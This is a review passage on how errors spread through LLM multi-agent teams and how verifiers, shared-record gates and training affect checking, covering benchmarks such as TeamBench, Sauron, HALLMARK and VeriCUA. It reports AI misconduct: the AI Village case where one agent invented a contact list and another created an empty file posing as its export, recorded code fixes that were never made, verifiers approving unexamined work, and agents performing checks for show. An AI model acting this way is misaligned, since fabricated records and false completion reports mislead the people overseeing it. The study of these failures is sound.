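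Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how an error spreads through a team by measuring individual agents. They ran each question with and without an added error, and a judge model scored how much the error changed each agent's input and output. They then fitted a linear rule for how much of a change each agent passes on. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiplied these fractions along each path through the team and added the results. If one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on 50%, that path carries 30% of the change, and two such paths carry 60%.

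One study tested six team structures, including chains, debates and hierarchies, with three Qwen models. Its predictions of which conditions were most sensitive to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A regression directly from the initial error to the final output reached 0.47.

The method was less useful for predicting the size of a change. Its average errors were 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly below the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and datasets, rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The method predicts changes in content, so it does not estimate the probability that a team's answer is wrong.

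### Correct and incorrect senders

An agent can correct a teammate's wrong answer or make a right one wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for both. It uses the transcript of a finished run to estimate the risk that each agent's answer is wrong. For every exchange, it estimates how the receiver's risk changes if the sender was correct and how it changes if the sender was wrong. It weights these two effects by the sender's own estimated risk, then moves on to the next agent.

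The method adds the effects on a log-odds scale. Suppose the receiver's answer alone suggests a 20% risk, or log-odds of −1.39. The exchange would add 2 if the sender was wrong and subtract 1 if the sender was right. If the sender has an 80% chance of being wrong, the weighted effect is

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4

and the receiver's risk rises to 50%. If the transcript suggested that the receiver had spotted and corrected the mistake, the effect of a wrong sender could be negative, and the estimated risk would fall.

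Ganguly and colleagues tested teams of four small Qwen3 agents, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, medical and web-based questions. They scored how well the method separated right final answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the mathematics and medical questions, including the exchanges between agents, rather than reading only the receiver's text, raised the score by an average of 0.02 in chains, 0.06 in hierarchies and 0.07 in fully connected teams. In chains, carrying risk estimates forward through several agents raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655.

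The method also detected errors that began with the receiver. When the sender in a medical chain was correct, the method still separated correct receivers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.68 with the smallest model and 0.88 with the largest. The study does not show whether errors grew or faded overall, and the estimated effects are associations rather than causes. The gains are also hard to compare across team structures because the agents' roles and prompts differed.

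### A chain and a shared store

An error can spread to more agents through a shared store than along a chain, because each agent can read the original entry even if others fail to pass the error on. Suppose each of ten agents has a 50% chance of adopting a wrong value it sees. In a chain, about one agent adopts the error on average, since each agent is half as likely to receive it as the one before. If all ten read the entry in a shared store, an average of five adopt it.

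The experiments by Yu and colleagues fit this pattern. On questions that required facts from several documents, a factual error in the material given to all the agents reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the same kind of error was in one agent's input. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but an error in the shared material still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 points, depending on the team structure. When the error is in the shared material, the agents also have no correct copy to compare it with.

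A shared store makes one part of the repair easier, because a single correction protects everyone who reads the entry afterwards. But the correction doesn't help agents that have already used the old value. If someone in the trial example changes 1,240 to 1,024 on the board, the 5.0% complication rate, the digest and the report all stay wrong. An agent that read the old number may still have it in context and could write it back to the board.

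Margalit and colleagues list the spread of outdated entries and the persistence of contradictions among the main failures of shared memory. Their system marks an entry as inactive when a newer one replaces it. This keeps later readers from using the old entry, but the team still has to find and withdraw the results that depended on it.

Wrong entries can last a long time if nobody looks for them. In *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of single agents with memory, 80% of planted wrong values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agents cited the altered record in 97% of their wrong answers, which made those answers look well supported. A model asked to diagnose these cases without feedback found nothing wrong in two thirds of them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that harmful content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

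### When the record drifts away from the facts

A team's records can also become unreliable without a single decisive error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this "shared-understanding drift". Agents adapt to each other's terms, habits and files until these no longer match the facts or the original task. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

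A team might begin by marking an entry "checked" only after comparing it with the source. One agent then uses the word for entries it has compared only with another agent's notes. Others copy this usage, and eventually "checked" means only that someone has read the entry. No agent made an obvious mistake, but a new reader will trust the entries too much.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file, named as an export of the 93 contacts, instead of reporting that there was no such list. Other agents then took the file as evidence that the list existed.

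The four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had lost more than eight hours by the time a person stopped the search.

This case started with a clear fabrication, so it combines an ordinary spreading error with drift. Pure drift is harder to measure because there may be no wrong entry to count, and the simple model of accumulating errors cannot represent it. Existing tests are also of limited help because, according to Reid and colleagues, they measure how easily agents adopt a wrong belief but not how strongly those agents later resist correction.

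## Can an agent appointed as verifier be relied on?

When one agent is appointed verifier, the others don't have to guess whether someone else will check the work. In a common design, one agent plans the work, a second carries it out, and a third approves or rejects the result. The verifier's reliability depends on its model and on the evidence it examines. In one large test, verifiers using small models approved about half of the failing work they judged.

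### Three roles with separate permissions

In many teams the roles exist only in the prompts, so a verifier can rewrite the code and then approve its own changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, prevented this by running each role in its own container with its own permissions:

| Role | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The full requirements and a short brief | Send messages |
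| Executor | The brief and the code | Edit the code, run commands, write logs, send messages |
| Verifier | The full requirements, the code and the executor's logs | Send messages, give the final verdict |

The verifier cannot run tests, so it must judge from the code and whatever the executor logged. A grading script then tests the finished work, which shows whether the verdict was right.

In the main test of verifiers, three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) filled the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, which makes 2,025 runs. The verifier gave a verdict in 1,083 of them:

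| Verifier's model | Failing work it approved | Good work it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The verifiers approved 669 submissions, but 384 of those (57%) failed the grading script. Rejections were much more reliable, since 394 of the 414 rejected submissions (95%) failed the script.

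These proportions also depend on how hard the tasks were. About 72% of the judged submissions were failing before any verifier looked at them. If only 10% had been failing and the verifiers had made errors at the same rates, about 5.6% of the approved work would have been bad, but more than half of the rejected work would have been good.

In the other 942 runs, the verifier gave no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. If a missing verdict counts as a rejection, the false-acceptance rate falls to 22.3%, because the same 384 wrong approvals are divided by 1,720 failing submissions instead of 778. A harness that blocks unapproved work would achieve this lower rate, but the verifiers would not have found any more faults. Over all 2,025 runs, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in only 679, or 34%.

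Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the grading scripts. But on a subset of tasks whose grading had passed an audit, the verifiers still approved 38.7% of failing work.

### How verifiers fail

Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the 384 wrong approvals. Some verifiers, most often those running on Haiku, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often those on Gemini, didn't compare the work with the requirements and just repeated the executor's statement that it was complete. Still others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

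All three could happen in the trial example. The verifier could approve the report without opening anything. It could read a teammate's note that the patient count was correct and repeat this in its verdict. Or it could open the paper, find 1,024 patients, put its own complication rate into the report and approve that. The rate would probably be right this time, but nobody would have checked the verifier's work.

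Separate permissions reduced verifiers' attempts to rewrite code but did not make the teams more successful. In a comparison of about 150 runs per arrangement, verifiers attempted 256 code edits when only the prompts assigned the roles and 72 when the containers enforced them. The teams passed 42.7% and 40.5% of tasks, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The pass rates alone would not have shown that many verifiers were doing the executor's job.

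Repeating a worker's claim is risky because such claims can be wrong in real systems too. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined all ten code fixes that a live multi-agent system had recorded as done. Eight records gave enough detail to check. In four of those eight, the file named in the record lacked the promised code, a call to it, or both. Matching code was found elsewhere in two of the four cases, so those agents may only have named the wrong file. With so few claims, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

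People can be poor verifiers as well. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, three people took the three roles, and the verifier approved the work in all 11 sessions. On average, that work passed only 60% of the grading script's checks. When one person worked with two agents, the person approved 16 of 17 submissions, and the median session lasted three minutes.

### Does a verifier improve the team's work?

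Two analyses of TeamBench disagree about whether a verifier helps. Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, and the average score on 155 tasks rose by 5.5 points. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, later reanalysed released TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

The two analyses used different measures. The average score gives partial credit for each check the work satisfies, while the pass rate counts only work that satisfies all of them. A verifier can lower one and raise the other. Suppose a team without a verifier satisfies nine checks out of ten on each of ten tasks. Its average score is 90% and its pass rate is zero. With a verifier's feedback, the team satisfies all ten checks on two tasks, only six on four tasks, and still nine on the other four. The average score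 falls to 80%, but the pass rate rises to 20%.

The measure is probably not the main reason for the conflict, though. TeamBench also has a leaderboard of 13 models on 90 tasks, which uses pass rates throughout. On that measure too, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better without a verifier, by two tasks. Other models gave very different results:

| Model | Pass rate without a verifier | Pass rate with a verifier |
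|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 27.8% |

Across all 13 models, teams with a verifier averaged 3.3 points more than teams without one, but across the 11 models other than Haiku and Sonnet, they averaged 0.6 points less. If Haiku and Sonnet were both among Heng's six models and behaved the same way there, those two alone would account for a drop of about 8 points.

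The missing check also probably doesn't explain Haiku's 1.1% pass rate. A Haiku executor that saw only the brief, with no planner or verifier, passed 31.1% of the tasks. Adding a planner should not lower the rate that much, so something else may have gone wrong in these runs.

TeamBench's default grading further complicates the comparison because it fails any run that doesn't end with a valid file recording the verifier's verdict, even if the work is perfect. Agents working alone often omit this file. Under this rule, Heng found that the full team scored 35.4% and a fully informed single agent scored 15.9%. When a missing file no longer counted as a failure, the scores were 36.0% and 31.1%. The change removed about three quarters of the team's lead, and the remaining gap could be chance.

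The strict sign-off rule explains less of the 11 to 12 point drop. In a team without a verifier, no agent has permission to write the sign-off, so the rule should have failed every run and lowered the team's pass rate from about 35% to zero. Since the drop was much smaller, the rule can't have applied in full, although it may have contributed.

The team's advantage also depends on the choice of tasks. On the hardest fifth of the 155 tasks, ranked by how a single agent did, the full team scored 15.7 points more than the single agent. On the easiest three fifths, it scored 7 to 10 points less. Kim and colleagues also report results for a 28-task subset, where the Gemini 3 Flash team beat the single agent by 5.0 points, compared with 0.5 on all 155 tasks. If Heng used the same 28 tasks, that choice favoured teams.

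Two of the tasks show that a verifier can help or hurt. In one, the team had to fix the build of a program written in several languages, and only the requirements specified the correct file layout. The verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken the build, and the team got full marks, while a single agent scored 45%. The other task was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The executor had written a patch that would have raised the score, but the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The executor overdid the change and broke a test that had previously passed. The team scored 25%, compared with 33% without the verifier.

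These results don't support a general rule that verifiers help or hurt. The 5.5-point gain from removing the verifier comes from the model that approved the most failing work, so it is a poor guide to how better verifiers would perform. The 11-to-12-point difference may depend on a few models and on favourable tasks. Heng also calls the reanalysis descriptive, because the arrangements differed in the amount of computation as well as in roles.

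### Opening the evidence

A verifier cannot make up for evidence that nobody on the team has. Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the TeamBench runs. In each of 40 tasks, the model had to identify the current version of a shared setting from a log of 60 changes. The last change was hidden, which left three equally possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 tasks right. A single agent got 12 to 17 right, depending on how long it could reason, and a planner with a verifier got 13. With a tool that could read the hidden change, the agent got all 40 right.

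When the evidence does exist, the verifier has to examine the right part of it. The Villanova study of failed runs found that failed verifications can have very different origins, and that each needs its own evidence. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs for agents' tasks, and compares them with programs written by ordinary coding agents. In one task, the database contained no record that a customer-service agent had checked the customer's identity. A coding agent's program accepted the run anyway, because the conversation included a date of birth. The Veritas program relied on the database and rejected the run.

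In another task, an agent had to write software that locates damage in a plate. A coding agent's program tested only the software's interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The Veritas program tested the software with damage at known points and detected the placeholder. Missing evidence can also make a verifier too strict. One program rejected a correct flight booking that included a free bag because it had missed the rule giving members that allowance.

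Sauron, a verifier that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, developed mainly at Scale AI, makes this search for evidence explicit. It receives a list of criteria, the final state of the agent's environment and a log of what the agent did. It then works in these steps:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigating agent searches the final state and the log with short queries.
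3. The investigator proposes a claim and says exactly where the evidence for it is.
4. A separate component opens that place and checks the claim. It compares exact values mechanically, and sends claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and another component accepts it only if the verified claims support it.
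6. Sauron attaches a receipt listing the evidence behind each verdict.

In one example, a user asked an agent to track the month's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that it had done so. One criterion required the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. Sauron found $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved, and marked the criterion unmet. A verifier that read only the agent's reply could not have made this comparison.

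Sanayei and colleagues tested several verifiers on pairs of runs, one clean and one with a planted fault such as a fabricated claim or an update that never took effect. All used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verifier | Planted faults it caught | Clean runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full log | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the log | 52% | 43% |
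| Autorubric, without the log | 51% | 68% |

Access to the log made a large difference to the two competing verifiers, but it did not make them check the log against the final state. Even with the full log, when an update had silently failed, both flagged the clean run more often than the faulty one.

Tests with parts of Sauron switched off also suggest that most of its advantage comes from reading the log. The tests measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding unmet criteria and penalises false alarms. Without access to the log, Sauron's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Without the independent check of claims, it fell only to 0.93, and verification cost 40% less.

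The model that checks Sauron's interpretive claims works from a fresh context so that the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. A TeamBench experiment shows why this might matter. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 285 finished runs, with and without the grading script's verdict in the prompt. Agreement between the models was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash marked 15% of the runs as passing with the verdict and 53% without it. The models seem to have mostly copied the verdict. Seeing it made Gemini more accurate here, but a worker's false report that all tests pass could mislead a verifier in the same way.

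Sauron's results don't show that an appointed verifier in an ordinary team could do as well. Sauron had a prepared list of criteria and a complete log, and both the tested runs and the planted faults came from personal-assistant tasks. It was less successful on a public collection of real errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it correctly identified both the location and type of 44% of the errors in general research tasks and 10% of those in programming tasks. The other verifiers tested scored lower on both sets of tasks.

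Separate verdicts with receipts also make disagreements easier to resolve. Across 2,586 criteria from personal-assistant runs, Sauron disagreed with human judges on 65. In 48 of these, it read the criterion more strictly than the judges did. Only three were about what the evidence showed, so clearer criteria would probably have prevented more disagreements than a better search would.

### When a search finds nothing

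Even a verifier that opens sources can misread a failed search. If an agent looks up a paper in one database and finds nothing, the paper may not exist, the database may not cover it, or the agent may have spelled the title differently.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake on verifiers that look for made-up citations. Its main test set has 1,119 references, some real and some with invented or altered details. GPT-5.1 working from memory caught 83.7% of the bad references but also flagged 41.1% of the good ones. With up to five database searches per reference, it caught 96.7% of the bad references and flagged 47.8% of the good ones. Although prompted to compare databases, the agent tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

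False alarms matter most when bad references are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 references are bad. GPT-5.1 with database searches would flag about 10 bad references and 473 good ones, and a person would have to check all the flagged references to find the bad ones.

False alarms were far less common when a rule-based program first compared every reference with several databases and GPT-5.1 judged only the ones the program couldn't decide. This combination caught 97.4% of the bad references and flagged 3.9% of the good ones, or about 39 in the example. These figures are an upper limit on performance, because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the test, and it may do worse on other kinds of errors.

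A more accurate model can also reduce false alarms without searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 91.6% of the bad references and flagged 16.1% of the good ones. But nearly all the real papers in this set came from 2021 to 2023, and most of the models tested tended to flag papers published after their training data ended.

A single verdict of "bad reference" also doesn't show what is wrong. The paper may not exist, or it may be real but listed under the wrong conference, and the ranking of the verifiers changed depending on whether cases of the second kind counted as errors. HALLMARK therefore records separately whether the identifier works, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is right, the entry is complete and the databases agree. An agent that checks a trial's registration could likewise report "no match in this registry under this title" rather than "trial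 not registered", which may be false. The next reader would then also know what to try.

### When the environment supplies the check

Sometimes the task's own rules can be used to check the work. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two agents placed objects into bins on a table. Each agent knew only some of the rules about where the objects belonged and could reach only part of the table, so they had to exchange information.

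At each turn, the agent proposed four actions. A program then discarded any that broke the game's rules, repeated information already shared or conflicted with what the agent could work out. For example, if A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, the agent can work out that A and C do too. The agent took the first action that remained. The program needed no training and no language model to judge the actions.

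With this check, the success rate rose from 51% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 30% to 70% for a small Llama 3 model that wrote out its reasoning. Part of the gain may come from having four attempts at each turn instead of one. The method also depends on a game whose rules a program can apply completely. In the trial example, an entry of 1,240 patients breaks no rule of arithmetic or of the shared board.

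Teams working on open-ended tasks can still use such checks for the parts that have exact rules. Heng tested teams of GPT-6 Sol agents, each made up of a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a limit of 20 commands. All five teams exceeded the limit, using between 57 and 72 commands. Four of five teams still exceeded it when the agents could see the running total, but none did when the harness blocked the twenty-first command. An earlier version of this safeguard made no difference because it counted something other than the commands the limit was meant to cover.

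## Do instructions or training make agents check more?

Appointed verifiers often approve bad work, so researchers have tried telling agents to be more careful and training them to check better. In one large test, a general warning that other agents may be unreliable had almost no effect. Prompts that spell out each step of a check have worked better, but they make agents write more. Training has made some verifiers check less often but more accurately. Hardly any of this training has involved teams, and none of the studies below trained agents to check entries in a shared record.

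### A general warning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested agents whose colleagues give poor answers without meaning to deceive. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent had to decide whether any of three candidates met a list of conditions, then calculate a figure for the one that did. The facts were in the private records of other agents, which it could question over several rounds. In the unreliable versions, one of those agents failed in one of three ways:

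| Failure | Example from hiring a mine director | What the main agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Reports the April background check, when the job requires the March one | Notice the month and ask again |
| Incomplete | Gives "between 5 and 30 years" of experience, when the job requires 12 | Ask for the exact number |
| Missed | Doesn't reply | Repeat the question |

Misaligned replies reduced accuracy the most for all thirteen models. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 96.7% to 90.7%. Sol asked for a correction in 46.6% of these tasks and Opus in 90.8%. In the hiring example, the reply itself named the wrong month, so the main agent could have noticed the problem without opening anything.

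The researchers then added the sentence "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the prompts of four open-weight models. With misaligned replies, Gemma 4 31B improved from 11.6% to 13.8%, and the other three did slightly worse. No score moved by more than 2.2 points with reliable role agents or with any single kind of failure. The largest change was in a harder version that combined all three kinds of failure, where Qwen3.8-27B improved from 13.5% to 18.9%. The warning added little work, as the average number of rounds changed by at most 0.17.

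Specific guidance helped much more. In a separate test with six models, Huang and colleagues told the main agent after the bad reply that an exchange needed repair, which exchange it was, what was wrong with it, or exactly what to do. With the full instruction, four of the six models came close to their normal accuracy on misaligned replies, and all six did on incomplete ones.

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which took part in both tests, could repair the error once someone pointed it out, but the warning didn't lead them to find it. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below their normal accuracy even with full instructions, so failing to suspect an error wasn't their only problem. A team can't use these instructions as they stand, because whoever writes them must already know which reply is wrong. The warning test left out the strongest models, which might respond better.

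### A procedure for every exchange

Someone who doesn't know where the error is can still tell agents what to do every time. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model one half each of a puzzle, such as a maze or a schedule, and had them solve it by exchanging messages. Across 11 mostly older models, the pairs scored 28% lower on average than a single copy that saw the whole puzzle. The researchers then added four rules to the prompt:

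1. Give a source for every figure, either your own half of the puzzle or a particular message from your partner. Mark anything else as assumed and keep it out of the final answer.
2. In your second message, ask your partner for one specific fact.
3. Before proposing an answer, list the facts from both halves and what follows from them.
4. Before the pair finishes, the other agent must redo the work, for example by retracing the route. "I agree" without the recomputation is invalid.

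They also tested the prompt with each rule removed in turn:

| Rules in the prompt | Rise in score (on a scale of 0 to 1) | Share of the pairs' loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.079 | 38% |
| Without sources | 0.051 | 28% |
| Without questions | 0.040 | 18% |
| Without the combined list | 0.075 | 36% |
| Without recomputation | 0.027 | 10% |

Each share has a margin of error of 13 to 15 points, so only the loss from removing recomputation is clear. In a separate comparison on 31 of the 32 puzzles, the four rules gave a smaller gain, from 0.402 to 0.439.

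With all four rules, the agents wrote 11,246 characters per puzzle instead of 7,854, or 43% more, although they took fewer turns. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 850 more tokens. Sun and colleagues report lengths only for the four rules together, so the length added by recomputation alone is unknown.

These rules would not catch the wrong patient count in the trial example. A partner that redid the division with that count would get 5.0% again, and a teammate's message counts as a source under the first rule. Relying on messages makes sense in a puzzle where neither agent can see the other's half. In a team with a shared record, the rule would have to name the original source, as in "open the paper and find the enrolment figure". Models can follow such narrow instructions very reliably, as GPT-6 Astra agents did when Abrahamsson and colleagues told them to check their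 workspace again.

### Training better checks

Agents that already check their work may still miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models doing command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the agents checked it 99.5% of the time, but they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. All the agents ran in the same harness, which may have encouraged them to check.

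To improve the checks, the researchers let a small model write a solution and then had a stronger model take over to test and repair it. They trained the small model on the successful takeovers. Across three small models, this raised success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points, 4 to 9 points more than training on the stronger model's complete runs did.

### A reward that depends on looking

An agent also has to learn when a check is worth making. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a verifier that decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. One model, the Judge, reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots. It can give a verdict at once or send a second model, the Probe, to look for evidence in the open applications. The Judge's reward depends on both its verdict and whether it probed:

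| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved or invalid verdict earns −1.0. If the Judge always reaches a verdict, and is right with probability p without probing and q after probing, its expected rewards are

without probing: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

after probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Suppose a probe would make the Judge 90% accurate, so that probing is worth 0.60:

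| Accuracy without probing | Expected reward without probing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | Probe |
| 70% | 0.49 | Probe |
| 80% | 0.66 | Answer at once |

Once the Judge is more than about 82% accurate without probing, even a perfect probe lowers its expected reward. In the trial example, this reward would train the agent to skip a check that was worth four times its cost in the earlier calculation. If 5% of notes are wrong, accepting one unchecked earns 0.915 on average, while a check that catches 80% of errors makes the agent 99% accurate but earns only 0.69. For checking to earn more than skipping, the developer would have to raise the penalty for an unchecked error from 0.7 to more than 5.2.

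Prompted Judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4, agreed with the true outcome 68 to 70% of the time, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge from 69.6% to 74.1%. The trained Judge used 48 to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with two worked examples in its prompt. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 came from the mobile and web tasks, as the two were practically equal on desktop.

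Only part of the Judge's improvement came from the reward. The Judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 successful checks by another model, which raised its desktop accuracy from 73.7% to 79.4%. Training with the reward then raised accuracy to 82.0%.

Training also made the Judge's requests more precise. When checking whether a presentation setting was off, a prompted Judge described only the setting, and the Probe failed to find it in nine steps. The trained Judge also named the menu, and the Probe found the setting in two steps.

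### Penalties for a bad step

Rewarding only the final result may not teach an agent to check. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose four agents all use a correct patient count and get the right rate, but only two opened the paper to check the count. All four score 1, so none is above average and the method doesn't reinforce checking. If a program deducts 0.5 from the score of each agent that didn't open the paper, the average falls to 0.75 and training reinforces the two that did.

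Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied penalties of this kind, which a program attaches to the particular action that broke a rule. They recommend four design rules:

- Penalise an action that a program can recognise, such as changing a file without reading it. Don't penalise a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.
- Keep the reward for completing the task. With only a penalty for errors, a model learning to prove theorems stopped succeeding in all three runs.
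- Reward the correct action as well as penalising the bad one.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the correct action during training and can't easily fake it. In one task, agents had to read an access file before writing to another file. They never tried this, so no reward could reinforce it until the researchers added a demonstration.

On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on results broke rules such as "verify a precondition before acting" in almost every attempt. With the full method, nearly all attempts were free of violations and task success stayed high. In a test with real shell commands, a small model took 0.66 harmful actions per attempt with the full method, compared with 3.71 when trained only on results. It completed about a tenth of the tasks with either kind of training, so this test is weak evidence about more capable agents.

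### Training whole teams

Wang and colleagues trained a single verifier, and Li and Shi trained agents that worked alone. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained teams, although their agents exchanged messages instead of sharing a record. Each agent saw part of a table of ratings, and the team had to choose the best option. An agent earned a reward for reporting a rating that made the correct option look more likely to its teammates. The rating had to be correct and supported by something the agent had seen or heard, so agents earned nothing for lucky guesses or for repeating a teammate's error. Agents also earned rewards for requesting useful ratings.

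This training improved the scores of three small models on all seven collaboration tasks that were new to them. But it rewarded agents for using their teammates' reports, not for checking them. The scoring program treated the reports an agent received as true unless they contradicted the agent's own information. An agent that correctly doubted a report and left it out of its calculation could lose part of its reward.

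Other training affects what enters a shared record. *Learning to Share* (2026) describes a trained controller that decides which results to store in a memory bank used by several teams. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a trained team that shares "approved facts" and keeps uncertain hypotheses in private notes. No experiment appears to have rewarded an agent for opening the source of a teammate's entry before using it.

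### Checking for show

A reward or rule for checking may teach agents to appear to check without really checking. VeriCUA's reward creates a small incentive to do this. A Judge that is 50% accurate gets an average reward of 0.15 if it answers at once and 0.20 if it first sends a probe that finds nothing useful. Below about 57% accuracy, probing raises the average reward even if it adds no information. The trained Judge shows no sign of exploiting this incentive. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, 62% of its Probe's actions looked for relevant evidence, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4's.

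In a bug-fixing experiment, Li and Shi rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for running tests, among other good habits. By the end of training, the model ran about 8 tests per attempt in one run and 13 in the other, but it still fixed almost no bugs. Li and Shi consider this better discipline in a model too weak for the task. The number of tests alone can't show whether the model used the test results.

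Agents can also write out a check without verifying anything. In one maze, before Sun and colleagues added their rules, a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent drew a map with a wall on one square. Directly below the map, it wrote a check of its route that listed the same square as open, then ended the conversation. This might satisfy a rule that requires only visible recomputation.

The harness's tool log would show whether an agent opened the source, and software can require it to. But an agent can open the source without comparing the number against it. To test for that, a developer could give the agent some entries that match their sources and some that don't, without saying which. If it approves both kinds equally often, its checks are useless, however thorough they look. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison by recreating each solution as it stood before the agent's check and running the official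 test on it. The agents' checks distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones, but only weakly, passing 90% of the correct solutions and roughly 38% of the wrong ones.

Someone other than the agent should choose the test cases. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to check solutions to a task. They often missed faults in these programs because they tested them on solutions that shared the programs' mistaken assumptions, or never confirmed that a correct solution would pass. A developer can also recheck a sample of the entries that a working team has marked as verified, much as *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* did with recorded code fixes. If these audit results later become part of the training reward, the developer will need to plant new errors, because agents may learn to recognise the old ones.

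## What should an entry carry before others may use it?

Instructions and training don't guarantee that an agent will check an entry, so some designers build checks into the shared record. A gate can keep an entry out of the record until a check supports it, and extra fields can show its origin and who has checked it. In tests, such designs have kept out some wrong entries and made others easier to trace. But most of them establish where an entry came from without establishing whether it is true.

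### A gate on a board of notes

Zhou (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents*, tested a gate in CoSee, a system that answers questions about slides, charts and other images. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A model either answered directly or first wrote notes on a board and then answered from the image and the notes. In a third arrangement, two copies of the model shared the board, one looking for evidence and the other for contradictions. The main model, with 4 billion parameters, got these scores:

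| Task and measure | No board | One agent with a board | Two agents with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, exact answers | 68.0% | 68.5% | 57.0% |
| Charts, exact answers | 13.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Open-ended questions, word overlap with a reference answer (0 to 1) | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.061 |

On chart questions, wrong notes often led to wrong answers. One question asked how many people strongly favoured the death penalty, and the correct answer was 1,379. The model wrote "27% strongly favor" on the board and then answered 27.

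Zhou then added a gate for the chart questions. After proposing a note, the same model looked at the chart again and labelled the note supported, unsupported or uncertain. Only supported notes went on the board. This raised the score from 8.1% to 13.1%, which recovered most of the loss but was still no better than the score without a board.

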